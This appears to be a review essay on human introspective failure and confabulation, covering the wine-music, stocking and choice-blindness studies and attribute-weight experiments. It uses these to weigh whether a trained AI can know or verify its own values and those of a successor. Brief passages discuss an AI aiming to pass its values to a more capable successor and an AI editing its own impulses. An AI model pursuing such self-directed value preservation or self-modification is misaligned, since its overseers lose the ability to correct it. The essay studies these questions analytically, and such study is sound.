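# Human introspective failure and confabulation as an analogy for an AI's knowledge of its own values

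## The argument from human self-ignorance to AI self-ignorance

People often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they made a choice. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as some evidence that a trained AI might not know its own motives either. If so, it could not check that it still has the values its makers intended, or that a system it builds has them.

In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) played French and German music on alternate days for two weeks from a display of French and German wines in a British supermarket. French wine outsold German on the French days, and German outsold French on the German days. The New York Times (1997) reported that 44 customers, about half the buyers, filled in a questionnaire. They showed a general preference for French wine, and only 6 answered yes to "Did the type of music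 playing influence your choice of wine?" Suppose one of the other 38 bought a Riesling on a German day and explained that he wanted something light to go with fish. He would be sincere and confident, but quite possibly wrong about why he chose it.

For any single shopper, the evidence supports only "quite possibly", since some of the 38 would have bought the same bottle in silence. Perhaps the music moved only the six who noticed it. A commenter under Yvain's *The limits of introspection*, a blog survey of such experiments, raised this worry about a different study. If only those six in 44, about 14 percent, followed the music, German wine could outsell French on German days only if fewer than about 58 percent of the other customers favoured French. That is possible, but the margin is narrow. The sample was also small, and *Wine psychology*, a review of research on wine drinkers, points out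 that the store sold only 82 of the bottles in question. Another review, *Multisensory Flavour Perception*, cites extensive evidence from other venues that background music sways choices, mostly without people realizing it.

Suppose someone asks a language model why it ranked one job applicant above another, and it writes a tidy paragraph about relevant experience. Or suppose someone asks what it cares about, and it answers "honesty". Is the model any better placed than the man with the Riesling to know whether its answer is true? If not, does it have another way to find out?

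### Weights, activations and talk about oneself

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps on an input, which is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. The resulting numbers, called *activations*, are passed to the next layer. For one layer, h = f(Wx), where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is the table of weights, f is the fixed function and h is the layer's activations. Once an ordinary network has been trained, its weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations are recomputed for each input.

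Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values, runs an example through the network and scores the output with a number called the loss, L, which is high when the output is bad. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, how much the loss would change if w changed slightly, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The procedure repeats over an enormous number of examples and never produces a written goal that anyone could later look up. If the finished network favours some outcomes over others, that tendency comes from the combined effect of billions of weights.

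A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people mostly wrote. People often explain themselves in that text, in diaries, interviews and arguments, so to predict it well the model has to learn which sorts of reasons people give for which sorts of acts. Developers then use *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on narrower material such as sample conversations or answers that human raters preferred, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that uses the word "I". This material can include statements about the model, which the model can learn to repeat. A language model would therefore talk fluently about its reasons and values whether or not it had any access to them, so the fluency is not evidence either way.

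A language model computes with its weights but does not normally receive them as input. Its later layers do take in the activations that earlier layers computed, and while producing one word, a typical model can also draw on activations stored from the words before. The model therefore has a physical channel through which it might report on what is happening inside it at the moment, but no equally direct channel to its weights. Whether training ever teaches a model to use its access to activations to describe itself is an empirical question.

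### A state, a cause and a value

Here, a *value* is a lasting disposition, shown across many choices, to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Several of the writers below call it a goal. *Introspection* is learning about one's own mental or internal states by a route that outsiders do not have. A *self-report* is any statement that a person or a model makes about its own states, reasons or values, whether or not introspection produced it. For example, someone who works out from his bank statements that he is stingy, and says so, gives a true self-report without introspecting.

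*Confabulation* is a sincere but false or ungrounded account of oneself, given without intent to deceive. "Sincere" is an awkward word to apply to a language model, but the rest of the definition carries over to cases where a model's account of itself has no basis in the facts it describes and is not explained by an aim to mislead. *Self-opacity* is a system's inability to learn by introspection what drives its own behaviour.

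However, "what drives behaviour" can mean a passing state ("I have a headache"), the cause of one choice ("I bought it because of the fish"), or a lasting value ("I care more about price than taste"). A person may be good at knowing one of these and very bad at knowing another.

Introspection has its best claim to accuracy with passing states, and its reliability about causes is more doubtful. According to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge*, even philosophers who think people have privileged access to some mental facts (information that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks) doubt that it extends to the causes of their attitudes. The philosopher Sandis distinguishes the considerations a person acts on from the psychological factors that move him, and calls it a "rookie mistake" to treat the two as the same. So the shopper may really have acted on the thought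 that Riesling suits fish. His error, if he made one, was to deny that the music influenced his choice.

Unlike a passing mental state, a lasting value extends over many occasions, so even a perfectly accurate look at one moment of a person's mental life would not reveal it. The person would have to remember many occasions and generalize, which an observer with good records could also do. The contrast is sharper in a neural network, where a passing state corresponds roughly to activations and a value to a pattern that the weights produce over many inputs. Both the activations and the weights help cause any single answer.

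The wine study is about errors in explaining what caused a choice, while the worry about AI is about errors in knowing one's values. A person who infers his values from mistaken beliefs about why he made his choices can get his values wrong too, but errors about causes don't always lead to errors about values. A shopper may be wrong about why he bought a Riesling and still know that he usually prefers French wine.

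### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People misreport the causes of their choices.
2. People's values shift with the way someone asks about them, or people partly make them up in answering.
3. These failures come from something that learned minds share.
4. An AI made by training is such a mind.
5. So the AI cannot learn its values by introspection.
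6. So the AI cannot verify its own values or those of its successors.

Writers tend to give only parts of this argument. *The meta-reasoning illusion* (Coyne, 2025) moves from psychology to machines in one sentence, saying that insofar as neural networks approximate aspects of human cognition, their behaviour supports the view that explanations follow decisions and do not determine them. The "insofar as" clause takes the place of steps 3 and 4.

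The first two premises are empirical claims about people. The classic evidence for the first is a set of experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977. IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* defends a strong version of this premise, in which people improvise their justifications when asked and genuine introspection plays no part. A modest version holds only that people often get their reasons wrong, especially when the real cause looks unlikely. The "cannot" in step 5 needs something close to the strong version. Even if everything else is granted, "people often misreport" supports at most "an AI may often misreport".

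The second premise conflates two situations that call for different responses. A person may have a settled value and fail to see it, or may have no settled value to see. In the comments under his own post, Yvain leans toward the latter. He says that if he eats dinner at six every day, he can generalize and call this a preference, but it would be false that a stable preference for six o'clock causes each dinner. Such a person has no hidden preference to discover. The distinction matters in practice for an AI, because a better instrument might find a hidden value, but if the AI has no settled value, the correct finding would be that its choices vary with the circumstances.

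The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is also an empirical claim. Because it is a claim about causes, it is much harder to establish than a list of human mistakes. Step 4 is trivial only on some readings of step 3, even though a trained network is clearly a learned system. If human self-ignorance comes from storing what one has learned in billions of small adjustments, then a network has it too. If it comes from a weak link between the parts of the brain that decide and the parts that talk, or from the need to look consistent in front of other people, then a network might well lack it. The argument works only if steps 3 and 4 are both true on the same reading.

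The move from 5 to 6 is a separate inference that depends on the unstated premise that self-knowledge can come only from introspection. The wine study is a counterexample, because North and colleagues discovered the effect by counting bottles, and a customer with the same sales figures could have discovered it too. An AI might study records of its own behaviour, run copies of itself on test cases, or examine its weights with the tools an outside researcher would use. Perhaps none of these methods would work well enough, but showing that would take a further argument.

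Writers on AI risk disagree about this. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI's learned goals would be about as hard for the AI to decipher as for its makers. Yet he allows, on the Alignment Forum, that an AI might notice a drift in its values if it "had solved interpretability", the problem of working out what a network's internal numbers do. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs may one day understand and edit "their own mess of weights". Another page there, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, describes a hypothetical AI that correctly identifies its own impulse toward curiosity as a crude substitute for explicit calculation and removes it. That scenario presupposes some of the self-knowledge that the six-step argument rules out.

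### Why a successor raises the stakes

An AI that wanted its present values to guide a more capable successor would have its own reason to care about step 6. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines the problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned to themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) had described the underlying incentive years earlier, in *AGI-08 Talk*. He argues that a system that improves itself changes its entire future, so a modification that subtly altered its goals could do damage, judged by its present goals, for as long as the system runs. He adds that its designers may have left those goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", so the system had better work out what they are before it lets later versions modify themselves. A self-opaque AI would have to do this without being able to consult itself, and it could easily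 hold its successor to the wrong standard.

Not everyone accepts that the goals must be made explicit first. The opening post of *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a forum discussion of Omohundro's paper, expresses doubt that a program without an explicit goal-directed design would have any particular reason to stabilize its goals. Later in the thread, a participant suggests that an agent can perhaps construct a successor without specifying its goals, just as one can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. An exact copy, for example, inherits the original's values without anyone needing to know what they are. But an exact copy is no more capable than the original, and training it to be more capable may change its values. The original may still succeed in passing on its values, but it will not know that it has succeeded unless it can check.

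### What an analogy can establish

In an argument by analogy, we observe that two things share a feature and that one of them also has a certain failing, and we infer that the other probably has that failing too. The argument is only as strong as the connection between the feature and the failing.

The human eye and the camera both focus light through a lens onto a sensitive surface, but only the eye has a blind spot. Its nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, while a camera's wiring does not have to pass through the picture area. The octopus, whose nerve fibres run behind the retina, has no blind spot either. The blind spot therefore comes from a particular layout, not from forming images as such. Someone who didn't know this could still reasonably start by guessing that cameras have a blind spot too, because the guess suggests something to look for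 and an explanation to test.

Human confabulation suggests the hypothesis that neural networks misdescribe themselves. It also suggests mechanisms, though researchers would have to find each one in a network. One candidate is a disconnect between making a decision and explaining it. IAI illustrates this with a thought experiment in which only the right hemisphere of the brain performs a task. The left hemisphere, which handles most of language in most people, cannot know where the behaviour came from but should still produce a plausible story. In a language model, the same weights produce both the choice and, at a later step, the explanation, so a similar disconnect might or might not occur. Coyne points to another candidate, the human desire for coherent explanations that fit cultural expectations. Fine-tuning on the approval of human raters could push a model towards such explanations too,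 though by quite a different route.

Language models add a difficulty that the camera does not, because developers train them to imitate human explanations, including wrong ones. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern of plausible wrong reasons even if its internal workings shared nothing relevant with a brain's. So a resemblance between human and machine self-reports is weaker support for step 3 than it first appears. A more informative experiment would test whether a model's reports track facts about its own workings that it could not have learned from human text.

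## People's reports of why they chose

The first step of the argument is that people misreport the causes of their choices. Much of the case for it goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed existing experiments, added a series of small new ones, and concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

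Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. A man asked for his mother's maiden name answers at once, but if asked how he came up with it, he can only say that it just came to him. He can observe only the result of remembering, not the process. Most people will accept this about memory. Nisbett and Wilson claim that choosing and judging work the same way. The obvious difficulty is that the same man will talk fluently about why he took his job, so they need to explain where that answer comes from.

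They propose that someone explaining his own choice works out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. He gets most of his theories about such things from his culture, and many of them are good, so his explanations will sometimes be correct. But on this view, even his correct explanations are guesses rather than the result of introspection.

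Nisbett and Wilson deny only that people can observe the process that leads from a stimulus to a response. They allow that a person knows a great deal about himself that others don't, including what he is attending to, what he feels, how he rates something and what he plans to do. They call this *content*. On their view, a shopper can know that she prefers one nightgown to another, and she may also know her values, but she cannot observe how she came to prefer that nightgown.

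### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson ran their best-known experiment under the guise of a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance. In a companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people again chose the right-most garment disproportionately often. The researchers discovered the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

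They were also unsure how position affected people's choices. Perhaps people went along the row from left to right and held off choosing, as they would when shopping around. If so, their choice depended on which pair they saw last, and a shopper had some excuse for denying that the pair's place on the table had influenced her. She was still wrong in the sense that matters here if she would not have chosen the same pair in another place. As with the wine, however, the totals don't show which shoppers were wrong. Later experiments on choice blindness avoid this problem by having people explain choices they never made.

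In another of the experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first detergent that came to mind, along with examples from other categories. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet when the experimenters asked why they had said Tide, they talked about how well known the brand was, what their mother used, or the box.

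When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. This is weak evidence of partial awareness, because the number of students who claimed an influence could differ widely from the estimated number influenced. Nisbett and Wilson estimated the second number by comparing students who had learned a word pair with students who hadn't, then divided the first number by it. The ratio ranged from zero for some target words to a high of 244 percent, at which more than twice as many students claimed an influence as had probably been influenced.

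People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent said it had lowered at least one rating. A power saw is a plausible reason for enjoying a film less. If people judge causes by their plausibility, we should expect them to report imaginary influences that seem sensible and overlook real ones that seem silly.

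These studies don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life, because the researchers deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, raised a related objection, arguing that the data are unconvincing once one considers *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that tell participants which answer the experimenter expects. This objection is reasonable for the power saw study, since the experimenter apologized for the noise before asking whether it had affected the ratings. It is weaker for the stocking study, where asking about position would, if anything,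 have suggested that position mattered.

### The comparison with observers

We can't tell from wrong reports where correct ones come from. To find out, the researchers needed a second group, made up of people who could not have been introspecting. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used such a group in a study they published in 1977, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in their article.

Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors. Four were details that the file either included or left out: that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant. Each reader then rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and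 flexible she thought the applicant would be, and estimated how far each factor had influenced each rating.

Because readers had different versions of the file, the researchers could calculate each factor's actual effect. The effect of the coffee spill on liking, for example, is the average rating from readers whose file included the spill minus the average from readers whose file did not. A group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for her.

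The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Judgment | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. People in the culture know that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent, so a reader could give the right answer without introspecting. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced the readers, but still closely matched the observers' guesses.

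The errors that readers and observers shared are better evidence of a common source than the answers both got right. Both could have been right about intelligence because the readers introspected and the observers guessed well. But when two pupils make the same odd mistakes, a teacher suspects that they worked from the same source. Here the obvious source is a theory about what makes people likeable, which both groups had picked up from their culture.

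Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter standard for awareness. Psychologists had treated a correct report as proof of awareness, but under this standard the report must also be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the stimulus and the response. A subject who meets the standard must have some information that the observers lack. If her report is only as accurate as their guesses, she may still have access to her own processes, but the result gives us no reason to think so. Adair and Spinner argued that the test is confounded if it goes further and treats the similarity between subjects and observers as evidence that subjects cannot introspect.

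The correlations in the table should also be read with some caution, because each comes from only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so .84 and .77 are not significant on their own, and the difference between −.31 and .14 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a shared theory is that all four correlations in the middle column are high.

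### What counts as a process, and whose average?

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller complained that nobody could falsify the claim, partly because it did not define the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, a thesis that reviews the early debate, explains that a defender can say an accurate report described content and an inaccurate one failed to describe process. The psychologist Peter White added that one can always divide a process into smaller processes, so what counts as a product depends on where one stops.

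In a 1980 book with Lee Ross, Nisbett answered by restating the question without the troublesome word. The new question was whether a person knows that particular responses of hers depend on particular features of the situation. That can be tested by comparing people with observers, and it would count against the thesis if people regularly knew this better than observers did.

Smith and Miller's second objection was that averaging can hide accurate self-reports. Suppose Ann likes the applicant more for spilling her coffee, Bea likes her less, and both say so. On average, the coffee has no effect, and their reported effects also cancel out. An observer who guesses that coffee makes no difference will then look as accurate as they do, although each woman knows something about herself that he does not. Smith and Miller obtained the data from the job-applicant study and compared each reader's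 ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun, they found small but significant correlations, with readers who called a factor influential tending to give above-average ratings.

Critics also objected that each participant saw only one version of the file. Even the researchers could not have measured the coffee's effect from a single version, so it seems harsh to expect a reader to. Nisbett and Ross replied that people are in this position all the time because "life itself has a between design", meaning that we meet each person or product in only one version. They added that someone who sees many versions can infer the cause from changes in her own responses, without introspection. Showing each participant a single version is the better test of how well people explain themselves day to day, but repeated choices are a fairer test of introspection, provided that observers can watch the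 same responses.

White used repeated choices in a 1980 paper described in its title as a refutation. As MacCoun describes it, people rated how much they liked 32 fictitious characters based on a few pieces of information about each, and White used each person's ratings to calculate how much each kind of information had mattered to that person. Some participants reported on their judgments immediately, and others a week later, when they had presumably forgotten how they judged and had only general theories to go on. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate for three of the traits, but the difference disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done.

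Peter Wright and Peter Rip found a similar result in 1981. They asked high-school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges, then estimate what had mattered in their own rankings and in those of the rest of the family. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them, even though the relatives had known them for years and had just done the same task.

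But analysing people one at a time does not always favour introspection. In a study by Weiss and Brown that MacCoun also describes, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. They then estimated how much each had mattered. Their estimates differed widely from the weights the researchers calculated from the daily records, and a group of observers gave almost identical wrong estimates. Wilson and two colleagues later got the same result with a similar method. MacCoun could see no ready explanation for the conflict. One possibility is that a student ranking colleges deliberately compares relevant facts she has in front of her, whereas people don't arrive at a mood by deliberately weighing its influences.

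### Catching the process as it happens

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took a different approach in 1980. In their model, as MacCoun summarizes it, short-term memory briefly holds recently processed information, which a person can report by thinking aloud. Later, she can report only what she stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. People asked for their reasons afterwards may therefore no longer remember the information they need to answer.

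Nisbett and Wilson had partly anticipated this. In almost all the research they discuss, the questions came right after the response, often within seconds. They also conceded that their studies could not show that people can *never* report their mental processes accurately. Showing that would require interrupting a process midway or coaching people in introspection, and they called such procedures "ecologically meaningless but theoretically interesting". MacCoun tried something similar. He had people evaluate 32 individuals from lists of traits. He told some to think aloud and others to attend carefully to the task, and gave the rest no special instructions. Their reports were accurate to a significant degree but did not differ significantly across the conditions.

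Thinking aloud would probably not have helped the stocking shoppers much either. A shopper might have said, "This one feels smoother," but she would be unlikely to say, "This one is on the right, so I am starting to like it." If position influenced her without entering her thoughts, even a complete record of those thoughts would not include it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, argues that the proper object of introspection is decision-making itself, not its psychological causes. It says that sceptics who rely on the stocking study wrongly ask whether shoppers can introspect those causes, and that they also mistake reasoning and remembering for introspection. On this reading, the shopper who felt and compared the fabrics may have been well aware of doing so, and her false denial that position influenced her choice came from reasoning about causes,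 not from introspection.

This may well mean that introspection is not at fault, but someone who wants to know why she chose still ends up with a wrong belief about what influenced her. An AI that could accurately follow its own deliberation, but not the influences that shaped it, would be in the same position.

### Fitting a model to each person's choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that answers several of these objections. The test measures how much each feature of an option mattered in each person's choices, then compares the result with what that person says.

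Suppose Mia is looking for a flat and cares about rent, distance from work and size. Score every flat from 0 to 1 on each of these attributes, where 1 is best, so that 1 means the cheapest, the nearest or the largest. An *attribute weight* is the amount that an attribute counts for Mia. (It has nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.) The value of a flat to her is then

V = w₁ · rent + w₂ · distance + w₃ · size

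Flat A is cheap but remote and scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Flat B is expensive but close and scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. If Mia's attribute weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, flat A is worth 0.82 to her and flat B 0.57, so she should prefer A. If the weights are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, A is worth 0.47 and B 0.87, so she should prefer B.

People are not perfectly consistent, so a model of this kind turns the difference in value into a probability. A common formula is

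P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

where a larger k stands for a more consistent chooser. With k = 5, the weights that favour rent give Mia a 78 percent chance of taking A, and the weights that favour distance give her a 12 percent chance. If she takes A, her choice was 6.5 times as probable under the first set as under the second. One choice doesn't settle much, but after a hundred of them a computer can find the weights that make her whole record most probable.

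We then ask Mia to rate the importance of rent, distance and size out of 100. If the computer's fitted weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and she answers 90, 30 and 20, her ratings have a correlation of .99 with the weights. If she answers 20, 30 and 90, the correlation is −.81, and she is badly mistaken about how she was choosing.

In the real studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of options with nine attributes each. Two studies used hypothetical homes. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. The model also had to allow for shortcuts. Some people decide on a single attribute, some give equal weight to every attribute they consider, and some notice only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much.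 Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody weighs and adds as Mia does. Only 40 percent of these participants did, so earlier studies probably misjudged how much people know about how they choose.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes, and .57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still .75, .82 and .52 when such people were excluded. Participants were worse at identifying their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 percent got the whole combination right, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

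These figures surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of .44. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was .80. However, participants' accuracy varied greatly, from near perfect to worse than chance. Their scores on questionnaires about how introspective they were did not predict it, so people apparently cannot judge well how much insight they have into their choices.

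In the last two studies, observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant, tried to work out that person's attribute weights and shortcuts, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The original participants did better even without that bonus. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films, and their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. The observers in the job-applicant study had worked from one-line descriptions, so the participants here outperformed observers who had more information than those Nisbett and Wilson had specified. The five studies had 1,144 participants in total. Plunkett and colleagues have run a similar test on language models.

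### Influences that people have no reason to suspect

The two sets of findings can both be right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to give accurate reports when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. Rent in a table of attributes fits that description well, but the position of a stocking on a table and a word pair from an earlier memory task do not. The older experiments mostly used influences that people had no reason to suspect, while Morris and colleagues used attributes that people were looking at and trying to weigh. A person could report her attribute weights almost perfectly without knowing that she tends to pick the item on the right.

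People's advantage over observers is harder to reconcile with the 1977 thesis, which held that people's reports should in general be no more accurate than observers' predictions. The results may differ partly because the job-applicant study averaged out differences between individuals, while Morris and colleagues tested people on those differences. Observers can use a theory that everyone shares to predict that good credentials make an applicant seem intelligent, but they can't use it to predict that Mia cares about rent while her neighbour cares about size.

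Nisbett and Wilson made an exception for people who know from past experience how they react to something. Someone who has always hated small homes can report that size mattered without having observed how she made today's choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background were hardly better at judging what mattered to her. The researchers accept that this evidence doesn't rule the explanation out. Either way, the choosers had privileged access to how they had weighed the attributes, but whether that access came from introspection is still open.

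The strong version of the first step in the argument about AI now looks too strong, because people do not always make up their reasons from common theories, at least when the options come in neat tables and little is at stake. The modest version still holds, since nothing in the new studies suggests that the stocking shoppers were right about why they chose. The new results also concern something closer to a value than a garment's position is. An attribute weight measures how much a person cares about something, even if only over a hundred choices in one sitting, and Morris and colleagues caution that these weights may not match the ones people use when they actually rent a home.

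They also suggest an experiment that would combine the two lines of research. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways that would be hard to predict. If people who had seen such a cue could accurately report how their choices had shifted, neither a shared theory nor long familiarity with their own tastes would easily explain their accuracy.

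## Reasons given for choices never made

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of the stocking shoppers had given a wrong reason, because some would have picked the same pair wherever it lay. In 2005, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall of Lund University in Sweden, with two colleagues, avoided this problem by using a card trick. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people accepted the wrong photograph and explained why they liked it.

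Psychologists usually call such explanations confabulation. The label fits only if people believed the explanations they gave, which has been hard to establish.

### What counts as confabulation

Suppose a manager called Dana hires a man because he went to her old school, and her boss asks why. If Dana knows the real reason but says she hired him for his references, she is lying.

Suppose Dana hired him for his ten years of experience, but she misread his CV, which lists only one. She has made an ordinary error about him, but "I hired him for his experience" is a true account of why she chose him. If her boss asks two years later and Dana says she can't remember, she has forgotten her reason and doesn't fill the gap.

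Dana might also feel uneasy about favouring someone from her old school, and look for respectable reasons until she convinces herself that his references decided it. This is rationalization, which has a motive, in this case her wish to think better of her choice.

Now suppose the school swayed Dana without her noticing, so she has nothing to hide. Asked for her reason, she says at once that his references impressed her, and she believes it, though she barely glanced at them. This is a plain case of confabulation. The line between confabulation and rationalization isn't sharp, because someone who has talked herself into a false reason also gives a sincere but false account. That person confabulates with a motive, which Dana lacks here.

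A confabulated reason can even be true. If the references did sway Dana, but she mentions them only because managers generally do, her answer is right by luck. This is why the definition includes "ungrounded" accounts as well as false ones. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about where people's reasons come from, many correct reasons are confabulations too.

In the late 1880s, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients, many of them heavy drinkers, who could not hold on to new memories and sincerely reported false ones. A man who had been in bed for weeks might describe an outing he believed he had taken the day before. Around 1900, German-speaking psychiatrists began calling such stories confabulations, from a Latin word for chatting. Later writers extended the word to patients who deny that they are paralysed, and eventually to healthy people who misstate their reasons.

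That last step made confabulation much harder to identify. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that we can easily check a patient's story against the state of the world. But nobody had established what a genuine report of a healthy person's reasons looks like, so there was nothing to compare a suspect report with. The card trick was meant to provide that comparison.

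### Two faces and a hidden card

*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), a doctoral thesis, reprints the original article with its full procedure. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, he had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant saw no face for about two seconds, then picked up the card and explained the choice.

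The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter swapped the faces on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth trials, and asked for reasons on those trials and on three ordinary ones. Participants knew they would sometimes have to explain their choices, but not when. The researchers excluded two people who noticed a clumsily performed swap, which left 354 swaps.

Participants noticed only 46 of the swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. The researchers then interviewed them, told them about the swaps, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Immediate and later detections together came to no more than 26 percent, even including those from people who also picked out photographs that hadn't been swapped.

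The researchers let some people look at each pair for two seconds, some for five, and some for as long as they liked. Detection did not differ significantly between two and five seconds, but people with unlimited time noticed more swaps. The researchers also used two sets of pairs, which independent raters had scored at 5.7 and 3.4 out of 10 for similarity, but similarity did not significantly affect detection. Even people with unlimited time and the less similar faces noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps as they happened.

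Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no significant differences between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. The explanations were also about equally long, contained similar amounts of laughter, and used the past tense about as often. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those reports.

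Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One man said, "I like earrings!" about a woman he had rejected, but the woman he had chosen wore none, so earrings could not have been the reason for his choice. Such statements made up about 13 percent of the reports on undetected swaps. In another 11 percent, people gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. The remaining reports could not be tied conclusively to either face because they cited things everyone has, such as a nose or a personality.

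Johansson and colleagues looked harder for differences in a second study with 80 people, comparing 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones. They asked half the participants to keep talking for up to a minute, hoping that longer answers would reveal the invented reasons. Then they counted hedges, pauses, nouns, adjectives and many other features. The only two significant differences were in the longer answers, where people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment, and about fifty comparisons should produce two or three significant results by chance.

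### Did people notice and say nothing?

In a commentary on the second study, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard argued that participants might suspect a swap but be unwilling to tell the experimenter. They also thought the choice was trivial. A person who doesn't much care which face is prettier may find it easier to make up a new reason than to accept that her action went wrong. They suggested trying the swap on moral decisions, which should be harder to tamper with.

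Johansson and colleagues replied that they had tested almost 500 people, many of whom were very surprised to learn of the swaps. In the 2005 experiment, they had also described a hypothetical study with swapped faces to participants who had not reported any swaps, and 84 percent of them said they would have noticed. The researchers thought it very odd that these people might have already noticed the real swaps and kept quiet.

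The 84 percent who said they would notice a swap are weaker evidence that people missed the swaps than they seem, because someone who had noticed and said nothing could truthfully give the same answer. Her later denial is better evidence that she missed the swap, since the experimenter had by then revealed the trick and asked her directly, and she had little reason left to hide it. Still, some doubt remains. The opening interview questions about anything odd added only one detection to those made at the time. Nearly all the others were reported only after people had learned about the swaps, either because they finally felt free to speak or because they were guessing with hindsight.

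The team answered the complaint that the choices were trivial by citing an earlier study of theirs at a supermarket tasting stall. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then were secretly given the one they had rejected and asked to explain their choice as they sampled it. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and fewer than half even when the pairs were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Later experimenters extended the method to moral and political opinions, and others have tried a similar test on language models by presenting a model with words it did not produce as if they were its own.

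An earlier experiment in Johansson's thesis provides some evidence that people really did take the wrong face for their own choice. Twenty people chose between pairs of faces on a computer, rated both faces, and were later tested, without warning, on which face in each pair they had originally preferred. They picked the right one 92 percent of the time after ordinary trials, but only 33 percent after swaps they hadn't reported. Someone who had noticed a swap but kept quiet out of politeness would have had little reason to give the wrong answer in a memory test.

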